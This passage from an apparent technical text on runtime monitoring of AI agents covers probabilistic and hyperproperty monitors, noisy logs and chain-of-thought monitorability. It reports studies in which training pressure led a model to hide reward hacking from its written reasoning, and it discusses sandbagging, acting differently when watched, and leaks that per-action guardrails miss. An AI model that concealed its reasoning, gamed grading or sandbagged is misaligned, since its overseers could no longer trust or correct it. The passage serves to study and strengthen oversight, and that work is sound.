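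The bold version waits for more evidence and needs a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. It aborts at the i-th candidate of a run only when the run has left each state of the candidate at least α(i − log₂ ε) times, where α is the larger of 1 and −1/log₂(1 − p_min). If p_min is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the threshold is 14 times for the first candidate and 27 for the third. The monitor then aborts almost every bad run and at most a fraction ε of the good ones. If p_min is unknown, the monitor can raise α with every restart until it is large enough.

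On a Bluetooth model with 143,291 states, in which 20% of runs satisfy the formula, the cautious monitor needed an average of 9.0 restarts and the bold one 6.6, over only five repetitions. In theory, the bold monitor's expected number of restarts was at most 10. In the worst case, the total number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of states that can all reach one another.

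Restarting works better for simulations and test runs than for the firm's assistant, because a restart does not recover money the assistant has already sent.

### A verdict with a confidence

Fischer's monitor doesn't need restarts. After each event, it predicts whether the current run will satisfy the formula and gives a number for how strongly the trace supports that prediction. It requires the same conditions as the bold monitor: a finite chain, visible states and a known p_min.

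The prediction comes from the chain that makes the observed trace most probable. Fischer proves that this chain contains only the states and transitions in the trace, and that each transition's probability equals its observed frequency among the exits from its starting state. If a run has left "waiting" four times, and one of those times went to "confirmed", the transition from "waiting" to "confirmed" gets probability ¼.

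The method works only if the last state of the trace has occurred before, because otherwise the trace contains no transition out of it. If it has, the observed transitions contain exactly one group of states that a run can enter but never leave. A run of the most likely chain enters this group with probability 1 and then visits every state in it infinitely often. The formula therefore has probability 0 or 1 in this chain, and the monitor outputs "violated" or "satisfied" accordingly. This second zero-one law, unlike Lévy's, applies to a finite trace.

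The confidence is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the trace under the most likely chain by the highest probability the trace could have under any chain in which the prediction might be wrong.

Suppose the assistant handles one payment at a time and has the states *idle*, *paid*, *waiting* and *confirmed*. The formula is the confirmation rule, and p_min is 0.1. Consider this trace:

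idle · paid · waiting · waiting · confirmed · idle

1. The trace leaves *waiting* twice, once to *waiting* and once to *confirmed*, so each of these transitions gets probability ½. Every other state has only one observed successor, which gets probability 1.
2. The probability of the trace under this chain is 1 × 1 × ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25.
3. All four states can reach one another, so a run visits *confirmed* infinitely often and every payment gets its confirmation. The prediction is "satisfied".
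4. For the prediction to be wrong, the real chain must have a way out of these four states, for example from *paid* to a state *lost*. By assumption, that transition has probability at least 0.1, which leaves at most 0.9 for the step from *paid* to *waiting*.
5. Under this rival chain, the trace has probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The confidence is 0.25 / 0.225 ≈ 1.11, which is hardly any support.

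In general, the confidence is (1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ, where m is the number of times the trace has left the least-visited state of the final group. Each further round of payment and confirmation adds one to m:

| Trace so far | Prediction | m | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle · paid · waiting | None yet | – | – |
| The same, then waiting | Violated | 1 | 1.11 |
| The same, then confirmed | None yet | – | – |
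| The same, then idle | Satisfied | 1 | 1.11 |
| After 44 completed rounds | Satisfied | 44 | 103 |

With p_min = 0.01, a confidence of 100 would take 459 rounds. Without a lower bound, the confidence would never rise above 1, because the real chain could always have an exit too improbable to show up in the trace.

The guarantee is that, with probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and the confidence grows without limit. A confidence of 103 does not mean that the chance of error is 1 in 103. Calculating that chance would require a probability distribution over possible chains, which Fischer considers inappropriate for systems that people design rather than draw at random.

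The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a state. Suppose the assistant completes 44 rounds, and then the service loses the 45th payment. If the log shows *waiting* in both cases, the monitor still predicts "satisfied" with confidence 103, however long the wait lasts. In the most likely chain, *waiting* leads to *confirmed* sooner or later because it always has before. The mistake is treating "waiting for a slow payment" and "waiting for a lost payment" as one state. Fischer leaves partly visible states and infinite chains to future work.

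### Does a language-model agent have finitely many states?

A language model chooses its next output based on its context, the text it has received and produced so far. The context is therefore part of the agent's state, and it normally grows with every event. If the monitor takes the whole context as the state, no state repeats in a run where the context keeps growing. Fischer's monitor then never makes a prediction, unless the formula's automaton already determines the answer, and Esparza and colleagues' monitors never find a candidate.

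A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so the number of contexts is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of just 1,000 tokens. A useful p_min is also hard to find, because a message of many tokens can occur even if its probability is tiny.

To keep the chain to a manageable size, someone has to choose which facts each state records, such as whether the assistant has an unapproved invoice. These abstract states do repeat, but a language-model agent's next step often depends on more than the current abstract state.

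Suppose half of all runs begin with an email that makes the assistant careless, so that it skips approval for 6% of invoices. In the other half it never skips approval. A chain with the single state "has an invoice" gives the correct average of 3%. But for a run with 20 invoices, it gives a 46% chance of at least one unapproved payment, when the true figure is 35%. After the first unapproved payment, the chain still gives 3% for the next invoice, but the true figure is 6% because the run must be a careless one. More data would not correct these errors, because the state does not record whether the assistant has read such an email. Adding that fact to the state would correct them, if somebody thought to add it and the monitor could recognise the email.

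### Learning a chain from an agent's traces

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn an abstract chain from recorded runs and use it to warn of violations before they happen. Their system works in five steps:

1. Experts write a list of yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The answers together form the abstract state. The experts also mark which states are unsafe and which transitions are impossible.
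2. The program converts recorded runs into sequences of abstract states and counts the transitions. In a household example, the agent left the state "stove off, in the kitchen" 184 times, and 31 of those times it turned the stove on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
3. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that a rare transition does not get probability zero merely because it is missing from the data.
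4. While the agent is running, a model checker computes the probability that it will stay out of the unsafe states, starting from its current abstract state.
5. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the system intervenes. In one example the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt. It can also stop the agent.

The same scheme covers deadlines. A small automaton counts down the remaining steps after each trigger, and running out of steps counts as an unsafe state.

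Wang and colleagues tested the system on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without monitoring. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds of computing time.

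They also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With θ = 0.3, the average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on which of the seven scenarios was tested, and there were no false alarms. With θ = 0.7, the range was 0.77 to 38.66 seconds. The amount of warning an operator gets therefore depends strongly on the scenario and the threshold, and a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful.

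The formal guarantee concerns the learned chain. Let p be the probability that the true chain satisfies the safety property, and p̂ the probability computed from the learned one. If the learning algorithm has collected enough data to stop, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability refers to the random choice of recorded runs. Three conditions limit what this means for an agent:

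- It assumes that the abstract behaviour really is a Markov chain. In the example with careless runs there is no true chain for the learned one to approach.
- The recorded runs must come from the same distribution as the runs in use. By default, the algorithm samples its inputs uniformly, which may be quite unlike a real mailbox.
- The amount of data can be out of reach. The requirement grows with the square of a number that measures how errors in single transitions add up over a run, and for driving Wang and colleagues put it at 10⁷ to 10⁸. For ε = 0.05, their formula then demands more than 10¹⁶ visits to every state.

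For driving, they therefore recommend a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored and needs much less data. The driving experiments used 30 runs per scenario, far too few for formal certification. The results are evidence that the warnings can be useful, but the theorem does not strengthen that evidence.

The threshold also needs a time horizon. If the assistant skips approval for 3% of invoices, independently each time, its probability of obeying the approval rule forever is zero. Its probability of obeying the rule for the next four invoices is 89%, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene before the assistant had done anything. The monitor can give useful warnings only if the chain has states in which the risk is clearly higher or lower than average.

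ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it. AgentGuard, by Koohestani, instead learns a probabilistic model continuously while the agent runs, and checks quantitative safety and liveness properties against it. One such property could be "the probability that this payment gets a confirmation is at least 95%". Continuous learning lets the model follow an agent whose behaviour drifts, but early estimates rest on few observations and may miss rare violations. ProbGuard's guarantee would not carry over directly, because it requires all the data to come from one fixed chain, which is no longer the case if the monitor's warnings change what the agent does.

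## What if the monitor cannot see everything that matters?

The verdicts described so far depend on the monitor receiving every event. In practice, some events never reach it, others arrive without important details, and some are wrong. The recorded trace may then not be enough to decide whether the agent followed a rule, even when the full trace would be.

### When two runs look the same

Let τ be a prefix of the full trace, obs(τ) the part that the monitor receives, and b(τ) the correct answer to the monitor's question, for example whether τ is bad. In symbols, Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation is that, for all prefixes τ and τ′ that can occur,

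obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor that is always right can exist exactly when this condition holds. The proof takes two lines:

- If a monitor that receives only obs(τ) is always right, it gives the same answer to any two prefixes that look the same, so their correct answers must be the same.
- If the condition holds, the monitor can answer an observation with b(τ) for any prefix τ that produces it, because every such prefix has the same correct answer.

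Suppose the assistant has two invoices and the owner approves only the first. Here are two possible prefixes:

invoice(17) · invoice(18) · ask(17) · approve(17) · pay(17)

invoice(17) · invoice(18) · ask(17) · approve(17) · pay(18)

Only the second is bad. If the log omits the invoice numbers, both become "invoice · invoice · ask · approve · pay", and an approval for one task looks like an approval for the other. If the monitor flags both to be safe, it also flags a legitimate payment.

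The condition can also fail when a filter removes events that seem irrelevant. Suppose the log contains twelve events after pay(17), six of them mailbox searches and none a confirmation. The deadline of ten steps has passed, so the prefix is bad. If a filter removes the searches to save computing time, the monitor counts only six steps and outputs "inconclusive". A run with only the other six events would look identical to the monitor but would still be within its deadline. Attaching the original step number to each event fixes this. Ferrando advises checking the condition again whenever someone changes a filter.

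An observation can leave out a great deal and still be sufficient. The monitor does not need to read the owner's email if a trusted component checks it and records approve(17). The record must come from a trusted component because the assistant's own statement that "the owner has approved invoice 17" is not evidence of an approval.

Which observations are sufficient also depends on the question the monitor must answer. Suppose the monitor sees only payments, each reliably labelled "approved" or "unapproved". It can recognise every bad prefix, but it cannot tell when the approval rule for payment 17 changes from "inconclusive" to "satisfied", because that happens at the approval, which it does not see.

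### Inferring what the log leaves out

A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden event from its effects. Bollig therefore defines monitorability in terms of what an observer knows. The observer knows a fact if it is true in every run of the system that fits the observations so far. A property is monitorable for a given system and observer if, after any observations that can occur, the run could continue in a way that lets the observer know whether it satisfies the property.

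When the observer sees everything and any sequence of events is possible, this is the ordinary definition. With hidden events, it depends on how the system behaves. Bollig gives four small systems that show the range. In terms of the payment service, suppose it normally logs "ok" at every step, and the hidden event is a failed transfer:

| What the log shows if a transfer fails | Can the monitor find out? |
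|---|---|
| "Retry" messages, starting two steps later | Yes, within two steps |
| "Ok" at every step, as usual | Never |
| A blank at the step of the failure, then "ok" | Yes, immediately |
| "Retry" messages, starting after an arbitrary delay | Yes, but with no limit on how long it takes |

In the third row, the monitor relies on detecting that a step has passed without an "ok". If the log skipped blank steps, the third system would look like the second.

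An algorithm can decide whether a system and a property are monitorable in this sense when the system has finitely many states and the property is a temporal-logic formula. The algorithm builds an automaton that reads the observations and tracks every state the system could be in. It marks the points at which all the remaining possibilities satisfy the property or all of them violate it. As with fully visible traces, a graph search then checks that every reachable point has a path to a marked one. The formula may also refer to what observers know, but Bollig warns that combining knowledge with clocks quickly makes such questions undecidable.

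All of this requires a model of the system. Without one, any hidden event is compatible with any log, so the monitor can never reach a verdict about it. A usable model may well exist for a payment service with a documented set of states, but none exists for a language model, so Bollig's theorem is more useful for the tools an agent uses than for the agent.

### How a judge's errors add up

So far, events have been either visible or hidden. The privacy rule introduces events that are visible but uncertain. The monitor sees every message the assistant sends, but a judge has to decide whether each message contains personal data. The judge is a classifier, often a language model, and it is sometimes wrong.

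Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the assistant sends 200 harmless messages in a run. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A judge that is right 99% of the time therefore raises a false alarm in most runs of this length.

The judge's errors may not be independent. For example, if it misclassifies the firm's own address as personal data, and that address is in the signature of every message, it will flag all 200 messages. With an error rate of 1% per message, the share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the judge errs on either every message in a run or none, or as high as 100%, if it errs on exactly two messages in every run.

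The firm can limit false alarms to 5% of runs by dividing 5% by 200, which allows an error rate of 0.025% per message. This limit holds even if errors on different messages are dependent. Assuming independence would raise the allowed rate only to 0.0256%, so the assumption makes almost no difference for a target this strict.

Assuming that errors are independent is more dangerous when the errors are misses. Suppose the judge misses 10% of leaks, and the assistant sends the same customer's phone number three times. If the errors are independent, the judge misses all three leaks 0.1% of the time. If it misses leaks because it does not recognise that format of phone number, it misses all three 10% of the time.

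### Verdicts from a noisy log

Noisy runtime verification studies which verdicts survive errors in the record. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, consider four kinds of error: an event can appear twice, go missing, swap places with its neighbour, or turn into a different event. A property is immune to one of these if the error never changes the verdict on any prefix. The approval and deadline rules differ in this respect:

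| Error in the log | Approval rule | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| An event appears twice | No effect | A confirmation at step ten looks late |
| An event goes missing | A lost approval causes a false alarm | A late confirmation can look punctual |
| Two neighbours swap | A payment can seem to precede its approval | A confirmation can move past the deadline |
| An event turns into another | An approval can disappear | A confirmation can disappear |

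Even without immunity, a monitor can draw sound conclusions if there is a known limit on the number of errors. Suppose at most l events in the log are wrong. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the log contains k + l events of some kind, at least k of them really happened, because each error can add at most one false report. They also prove that no weaker test in temporal logic gives the same guarantee. With only k + l − 1 reports, l might be false, leaving k − 1 real events.

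If at most two events in the log are wrong, the monitor needs three flagged messages to establish that the assistant leaked personal data at least once. If the log contains no flagged messages, the assistant may still have leaked personal data up to twice.

We can estimate a probable maximum number of errors from a judge's error rate, though not a fixed one. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 200 harmless messages, the chance of seven or more false alarms is about 0.4% if the errors are independent. A firm that wants to be this sure before it accuses the assistant would have to wait for seven flags, and by then the assistant may have leaked a lot of data. Improving the judge would help much more than making the rule more cautious.

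A second log can also help. Suppose one log may have swapped at most one pair of neighbouring events, another may have recorded at most one event wrongly, and both show approve(17) followed by pay(17). Another of Ferguson and colleagues' theorems then implies that the approval came first, because the second log would have to contain two errors if the order were reversed.

### Checking a rule with uncertain facts

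A monitor can use the judge's probabilities, rather than yes-or-no judgments, to calculate how likely a violation is. The system in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this without assuming that errors are independent. It checks each tool call before the call runs and blocks it if the probability of a violation might exceed a threshold.

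Making yes-or-no decisions too early loses information. For example, an agent may want to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the second does. With a cut-off of 50%, a conventional monitor treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on how likely it is that both are.

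Calculating such a range for a whole run requires tracking where data came from. In another example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside address. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

1. The redacted file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed. With independent facts, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The highest possible value is 0.1, when the tool fails only on sensitive files.
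2. The combined file is sensitive if the redacted file or B is. Independence gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. The highest possible value is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, when the two never happen together.

If the firm blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it will block this message if it uses the worst-case calculation but allow it if it assumes independence. The gap is larger if an agent redacts the same file twice. If each redaction has a failure rate of 0.1, assuming independence gives a 0.01 chance that both fail, but a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again.

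The number of possible combinations of n facts is 2ⁿ, so calculating the exact worst case soon becomes too slow. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. The monitor then calculates the maximum risk that these looser constraints allow. Every real distribution satisfies them, so this maximum may be higher than the true worst case but is never lower, provided that the input probabilities are right.

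Those probabilities come from tests of the tools. For example, if a redaction tool makes no errors in 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds in real use only if the trials resemble real use. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot influence when the tools fail, which is a strong assumption for an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

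They tested the method on recorded runs from two collections of agent tasks, 197 from Intercode and 377 from ATBench, leaving out runs too complex for the exact calculation. They generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold. At a 20% threshold, their method blocked all the unsafe actions and no safe ones. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of the unsafe actions on Intercode and 88% on ATBench, while yes-or-no cut-offs blocked 72% and 84%. The average check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

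The method was guaranteed to catch every unsafe action in this test because it never underestimates the quantity that defines "unsafe". The informative results are its speed and its very low rate of unnecessary blocks. The test does not show how many real leaks the method would prevent, because that depends on the classifiers.

The method works poorly on long runs. If the assistant combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of containing personal data, the worst-case risk is 100%, and the monitor blocks the result. The worst-case risk is lower if errors are known to occur together, but someone has to establish that first. The method also has trouble with agents that write their own scripts, because nobody can specify in advance how each script moves data.

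### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the monitor can read this text, it has an additional observation that may distinguish runs whose actions look the same. For example, an assistant might pay the wrong supplier by mistake or because it followed instructions in a malicious email. The tool calls might be the same in both cases while the written reasoning differs.

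OpenAI measured how much this helps in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study's 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and fall into three types. In the first, the researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify how the model solved a problem. In the third, it has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

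The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flags at random scores at most 0.25, and one that classifies 90% of each kind correctly scores 0.81. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score, but it counts a test of the first type only if the change altered at least 5% of the answers.

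Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies also improved monitorability.

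*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring its actions alone. Looped models run their layers several times for each token, so they can do more computation without writing it down. When the monitor saw only actions, its score for a small model on a judgment task fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight. Scores based on the reasoning mostly held up, but they fell with more loops on the logic, science and engineering tasks when the model was under pressure to conceal.

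Scores like these depend on the monitor as well as the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* rates the chain of thought itself on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult questions. However, the ratings describe how models reason by default, and the paper's Google DeepMind authors think models that try to evade a monitor need separate tests.

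### How training can make the reasoning less informative

Several studies from 2026 show that training can weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. The clearest numbers are in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the grading rather than doing the task) rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

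Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even without penalising that reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models became harder to monitor after training on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of various personas, although the training contained no instruction to hide anything. Explicit instructions to hide information made the models even harder to monitor. The effect was weaker in longer agent runs, and prompting for openness partly reversed it.

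The evidence on whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor is mixed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that training a model to be brief can remove details that a monitor needs, even if the model can do its task without them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that such training mostly preserves monitorability, and that one model can reason at greater length than another and still be much less monitorable. So length is a poor substitute for measuring monitorability directly.

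Training can also work in the other direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the conditional mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y, given the prompt X:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the assistant skips approval for 3% of invoices, an observer who has seen only the prompt has 0.19 bits of uncertainty about whether it will skip approval for a given invoice. Reading the reasoning removes all of that uncertainty if the reasoning always reveals the choice, and none if the reasoning is the same either way. Training models to increase the amount of uncertainty their reasoning removes, with most weight on the least informative reasoning, restored much of the monitorability that earlier training had removed.

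### Can a monitor reach a verdict about intentions?

The firm might want a seventh rule, that the assistant never intends to bypass the owner. A monitor can check a related but different rule about text, such as "the reasoning never contains a plan to pay without approval". That rule is a safety property, and a judge can apply it with some error rate. The reasoning could show whether the assistant follows the rule about intentions only if any two runs with the same record had the same intentions, and Google's unmentioned hacks are evidence against a similar assumption about cheating. In Bollig's terms, an intention is a hidden event, and we have no model of the agent from which to infer it with certainty.

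Reasoning can still change how probable an intention is. Suppose the assistant deliberately plans to skip approval for 3% of invoices, and a judge flags every such plan that appears in the reasoning and nothing else. If 11.2% of the plans go unmentioned, as hacks did at the start of Google's run, an unflagged invoice has a 0.3% chance of involving one. If the unmentioned share is 36.4%, that chance roughly triples to 1.1%, and an operator can't detect the increase from the clean record alone. The operator has to measure the unmentioned share again after each round of training, using tests in which the right answer is known.

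A flagged plan is stronger evidence than a clean record, but it is not proof either, because the model may consider an option and reject it. It is useful mainly because it can appear before the payment is made. An unapproved payment violates the approval rule whatever the assistant was thinking.

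## Which requirements cannot be checked on a single run?

A customer called Baker asks the firm for a discount. The assistant searches the mailbox, sees emails from Baker and from another customer, Adams, and offers Baker 5%. If it would have offered 5% no matter what Adams had written, it has kept the isolation rule. If it offered 5% only because Adams had settled for that, and would otherwise have offered 10%, it has broken the rule. The trace can be identical in both cases, so even a complete log of the run is not enough to check the rule. We would also need to know what the assistant would have offered if Adams's emails had been different.

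### Requirements on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of traces it can produce. A system satisfies an ordinary property if every one of its traces does. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the systems that a policy allows. For an assistant whose behaviour is not random, the isolation rule is this hyperproperty:

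For all runs t and t′: if t and t′ differ only in other customers' data, then reply(t) = reply(t′).

This is a form of noninterference, a security policy that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Hyperproperties also cover averages over many runs. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be below one second is an ordinary property. If the requirement instead applies to the mean over all runs, it is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. The firm's rate rule is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

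Removing some of a system's possible runs can make it violate a hyperproperty, but never a property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If a developer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A firm that tests its assistant for leaks and then restricts the assistant's sampling would therefore have to test it again.

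A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation can be shown with at most k finite traces. For an ordinary safety property, one trace is enough. The isolation rule is 2-safety because two runs that differ only in Adams's data but produce different replies to Baker are enough to show a violation.

Two requirements that matter to AI developers cannot be checked on a single run. A model should behave the same whether or not it believes somebody is observing it, and it should not sandbag, which means deliberately underperform. A wrong answer in one run may only mean that the model couldn't do the task. To show sandbagging, an investigator needs a second run in which the model had no reason to fail and succeeded. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) places both requirements in this category, although its experiments cover only isolation and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed).

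### Why checking each action is not enough

Many agent systems check each tool call separately and treat a run as authorised if every call passes. This can miss leaks that only show when runs are compared. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when her busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so each offer looks fine on its own, but somebody who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the offer.

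They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these violations:

- The rule compares runs, and a run compared with itself shows no difference. A system that always produced this one trace would therefore comply.
- A monitor without false alarms must then approve every trace.
- It therefore never flags a violation.

The proof holds however intelligent the monitor is, so a better model would not help. Pandey and colleagues add that, for random agents, any possible observation could come from an agent that leaks or from one that doesn't.

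A monitor that tolerates false alarms could block every reply to Baker once the assistant has read anything about Adams. This rule is a safety property, and it is stricter than isolation because it also blocks replies that Adams's data did not affect. A more selective monitor could track pieces of text from Adams's emails and block only replies that contain them, but it would miss the discount, because the assistant can write "5%" without copying it from anywhere.

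Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten versions of the scheduling scenario, with three repetitions each. When judging one action at a time, eight models never blocked the leaking assistant. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked it in 3 of 30 cases but also blocked a harmless control once. General leniency does not explain these misses, because all nine models blocked an obviously forbidden forward to an outsider every time. When given both runs together, eight models detected the leak in all 30 cases and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17. Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six guardrails for agents and found none that compares runs.

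Some failures that action-by-action checking misses can be caught by a monitor that keeps track of earlier actions. In another test, an agent based on the open model Qwen3-30B was checked on each calendar disclosure separately. Every disclosure passed, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, there were still 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the failures and blocked no harmless runs. A monitor can calculate this total from a single trace, but a single trace does not show why the agent offered slot 11.

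### What a collection of runs can settle

Comparing records can reveal a leak that no single record shows. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a table that a real conference-management website showed to authors. The "session" column read "not yet assigned" for accepted papers and was blank for rejected ones. This difference was visible even while the papers' status was still "pending", so an author who compared the rows could work out the secret decisions.

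Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, extend good and bad prefixes to finite sets of finite traces. A set is bad if the hyperproperty fails however the traces continue and whatever further runs arrive, and good if it holds in all those cases. What a monitor can establish then depends on how the requirement refers to runs:

| Form of the requirement | Example | Can observed runs refute it? | Can they confirm it? |
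|---|---|---|---|
| For all runs, or all pairs of runs | Isolation | Yes, if a violation shows in finite time | No |
| There is a run | "The assistant sometimes refuses a discount" | No | Yes, if it shows in finite time |
| For every run there is another run | "Any reply to Baker could also occur without Adams's data" | Usually not | Usually not |

The answers in the first row assume that the requirement is not trivially true, and the answers in the second row assume that it is not impossible to meet. Monitoring can never confirm isolation because the next pair of runs may violate it.

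The third form suits agents that vary their replies at random, since it requires only that the same reply be possible without Adams's data. But we can't tell from the log so far whether an agent meets this requirement, because a reply with no counterpart yet may get one later, and even if every reply so far has one, a later reply may not.

A requirement can be that every run has a partner run whose events match its own, step by step, under some fixed test. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a requirement is unmonitorable exactly when some event does not match itself and every event has at least one possible match. If every event matched itself, each run could be its own partner and the requirement would always hold. If some event had no possible match, one occurrence of it would refute the requirement.

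Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a monitor can reach a verdict on such requirements if the number of runs has a known limit. If the firm closes the log after 500 runs, the monitor can check whether each reply has a counterpart among them. The verdict applies only to those 500 runs. An unusually worded reply may lack a counterpart only because nobody ran the assistant often enough.

A monitor for the approval rule can discard the record of a payment after checking it, but a monitor that compares runs generally has to store old ones. Some rules need little storage. If all runs must show the same sequence of outputs, the monitor can store only the first run and compare the rest with it. To check isolation, however, the monitor has to store the reply to every kind of request, in case the same request recurs after another customer's data has changed.

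### Using knowledge of the system

The verdict "usually not" in the table applies to black-box monitoring, which treats every further run as possible. A monitor with some information about which runs the system can produce may be able to rule out the missing counterpart. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring when the information is approximate and white-box monitoring when it is exact.

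Their example is a program that charges drivers a toll based on the hours at which a car passes three toll stations and the number of passengers. Under a data-protection principle, a station should report two different values only if they lead to different fees for some combination of the other inputs. This is a requirement of the third kind, and no collection of trips can refute it, because a combination that makes the fees differ could always occur later.

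With the program's code, their monitor can refute it in four steps:

1. It records a trip that passes the first station at 20:00 and another that passes it at 02:00.
2. It derives a formula for the fee from the code, a technique called symbolic execution.
3. It asks an automated solver whether any choice of the other inputs gives different fees for these two hours.
4. The solver finds that none does, because both hours have the night rate, and the monitor outputs "violated" after only two trips.

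The monitor never outputs "satisfied", because later trips may contain another unnecessary distinction. It may also stay inconclusive when the code is too complicated for the solver.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) generalises this idea. Its monitors call a *generator*, a function that constructs runs to compare with the observed one. In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid towards a secret target, and the monitor had to detect whether the robot's visible route revealed the target. The monitor typically needed one or two observed runs with a generator, but often needed hundreds without one. For the longest routes, the monitor without a generator found nothing in 2,048 runs because no two of them formed a suitable pair.

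Constructed runs can also prevent false alarms. In a test on 30 small programs, a monitor that looked for counterparts only among 200 observed runs reported violations for several secure programs. Symbolic execution found the missing counterparts.

These methods suit ordinary software, such as the payment service or the code that assembles the assistant's prompts, but they cannot produce a usable formula for a language model's replies. The firm can instead obtain a missing run by executing the assistant again with different data, which is called replay.

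### How much a single run can reveal

A particular leak may be easy to spot in a single trace, even though isolation in general cannot be decided from one. For example, if the reply to Baker gives a blood group where the delivery address should be, something has gone wrong. The firm might therefore consider how much a monitor could learn from the first run before paying for a second.

Xu measures this with the total variation distance (TV), which Kiefer and Sistla use to compare hidden Markov chains. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces without a leak and P₁ the distribution with one. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaking runs that it blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves, so a monitor that approves everything scores 50%. For every monitor that sees a single trace,

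balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁).

The proof is short. Let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. It approves clean runs with probability P₀(A) and blocks leaking ones with probability 1 − P₁(A). The average is

½ · (P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)) = ½ + ½ · (P₀(A) − P₁(A)),

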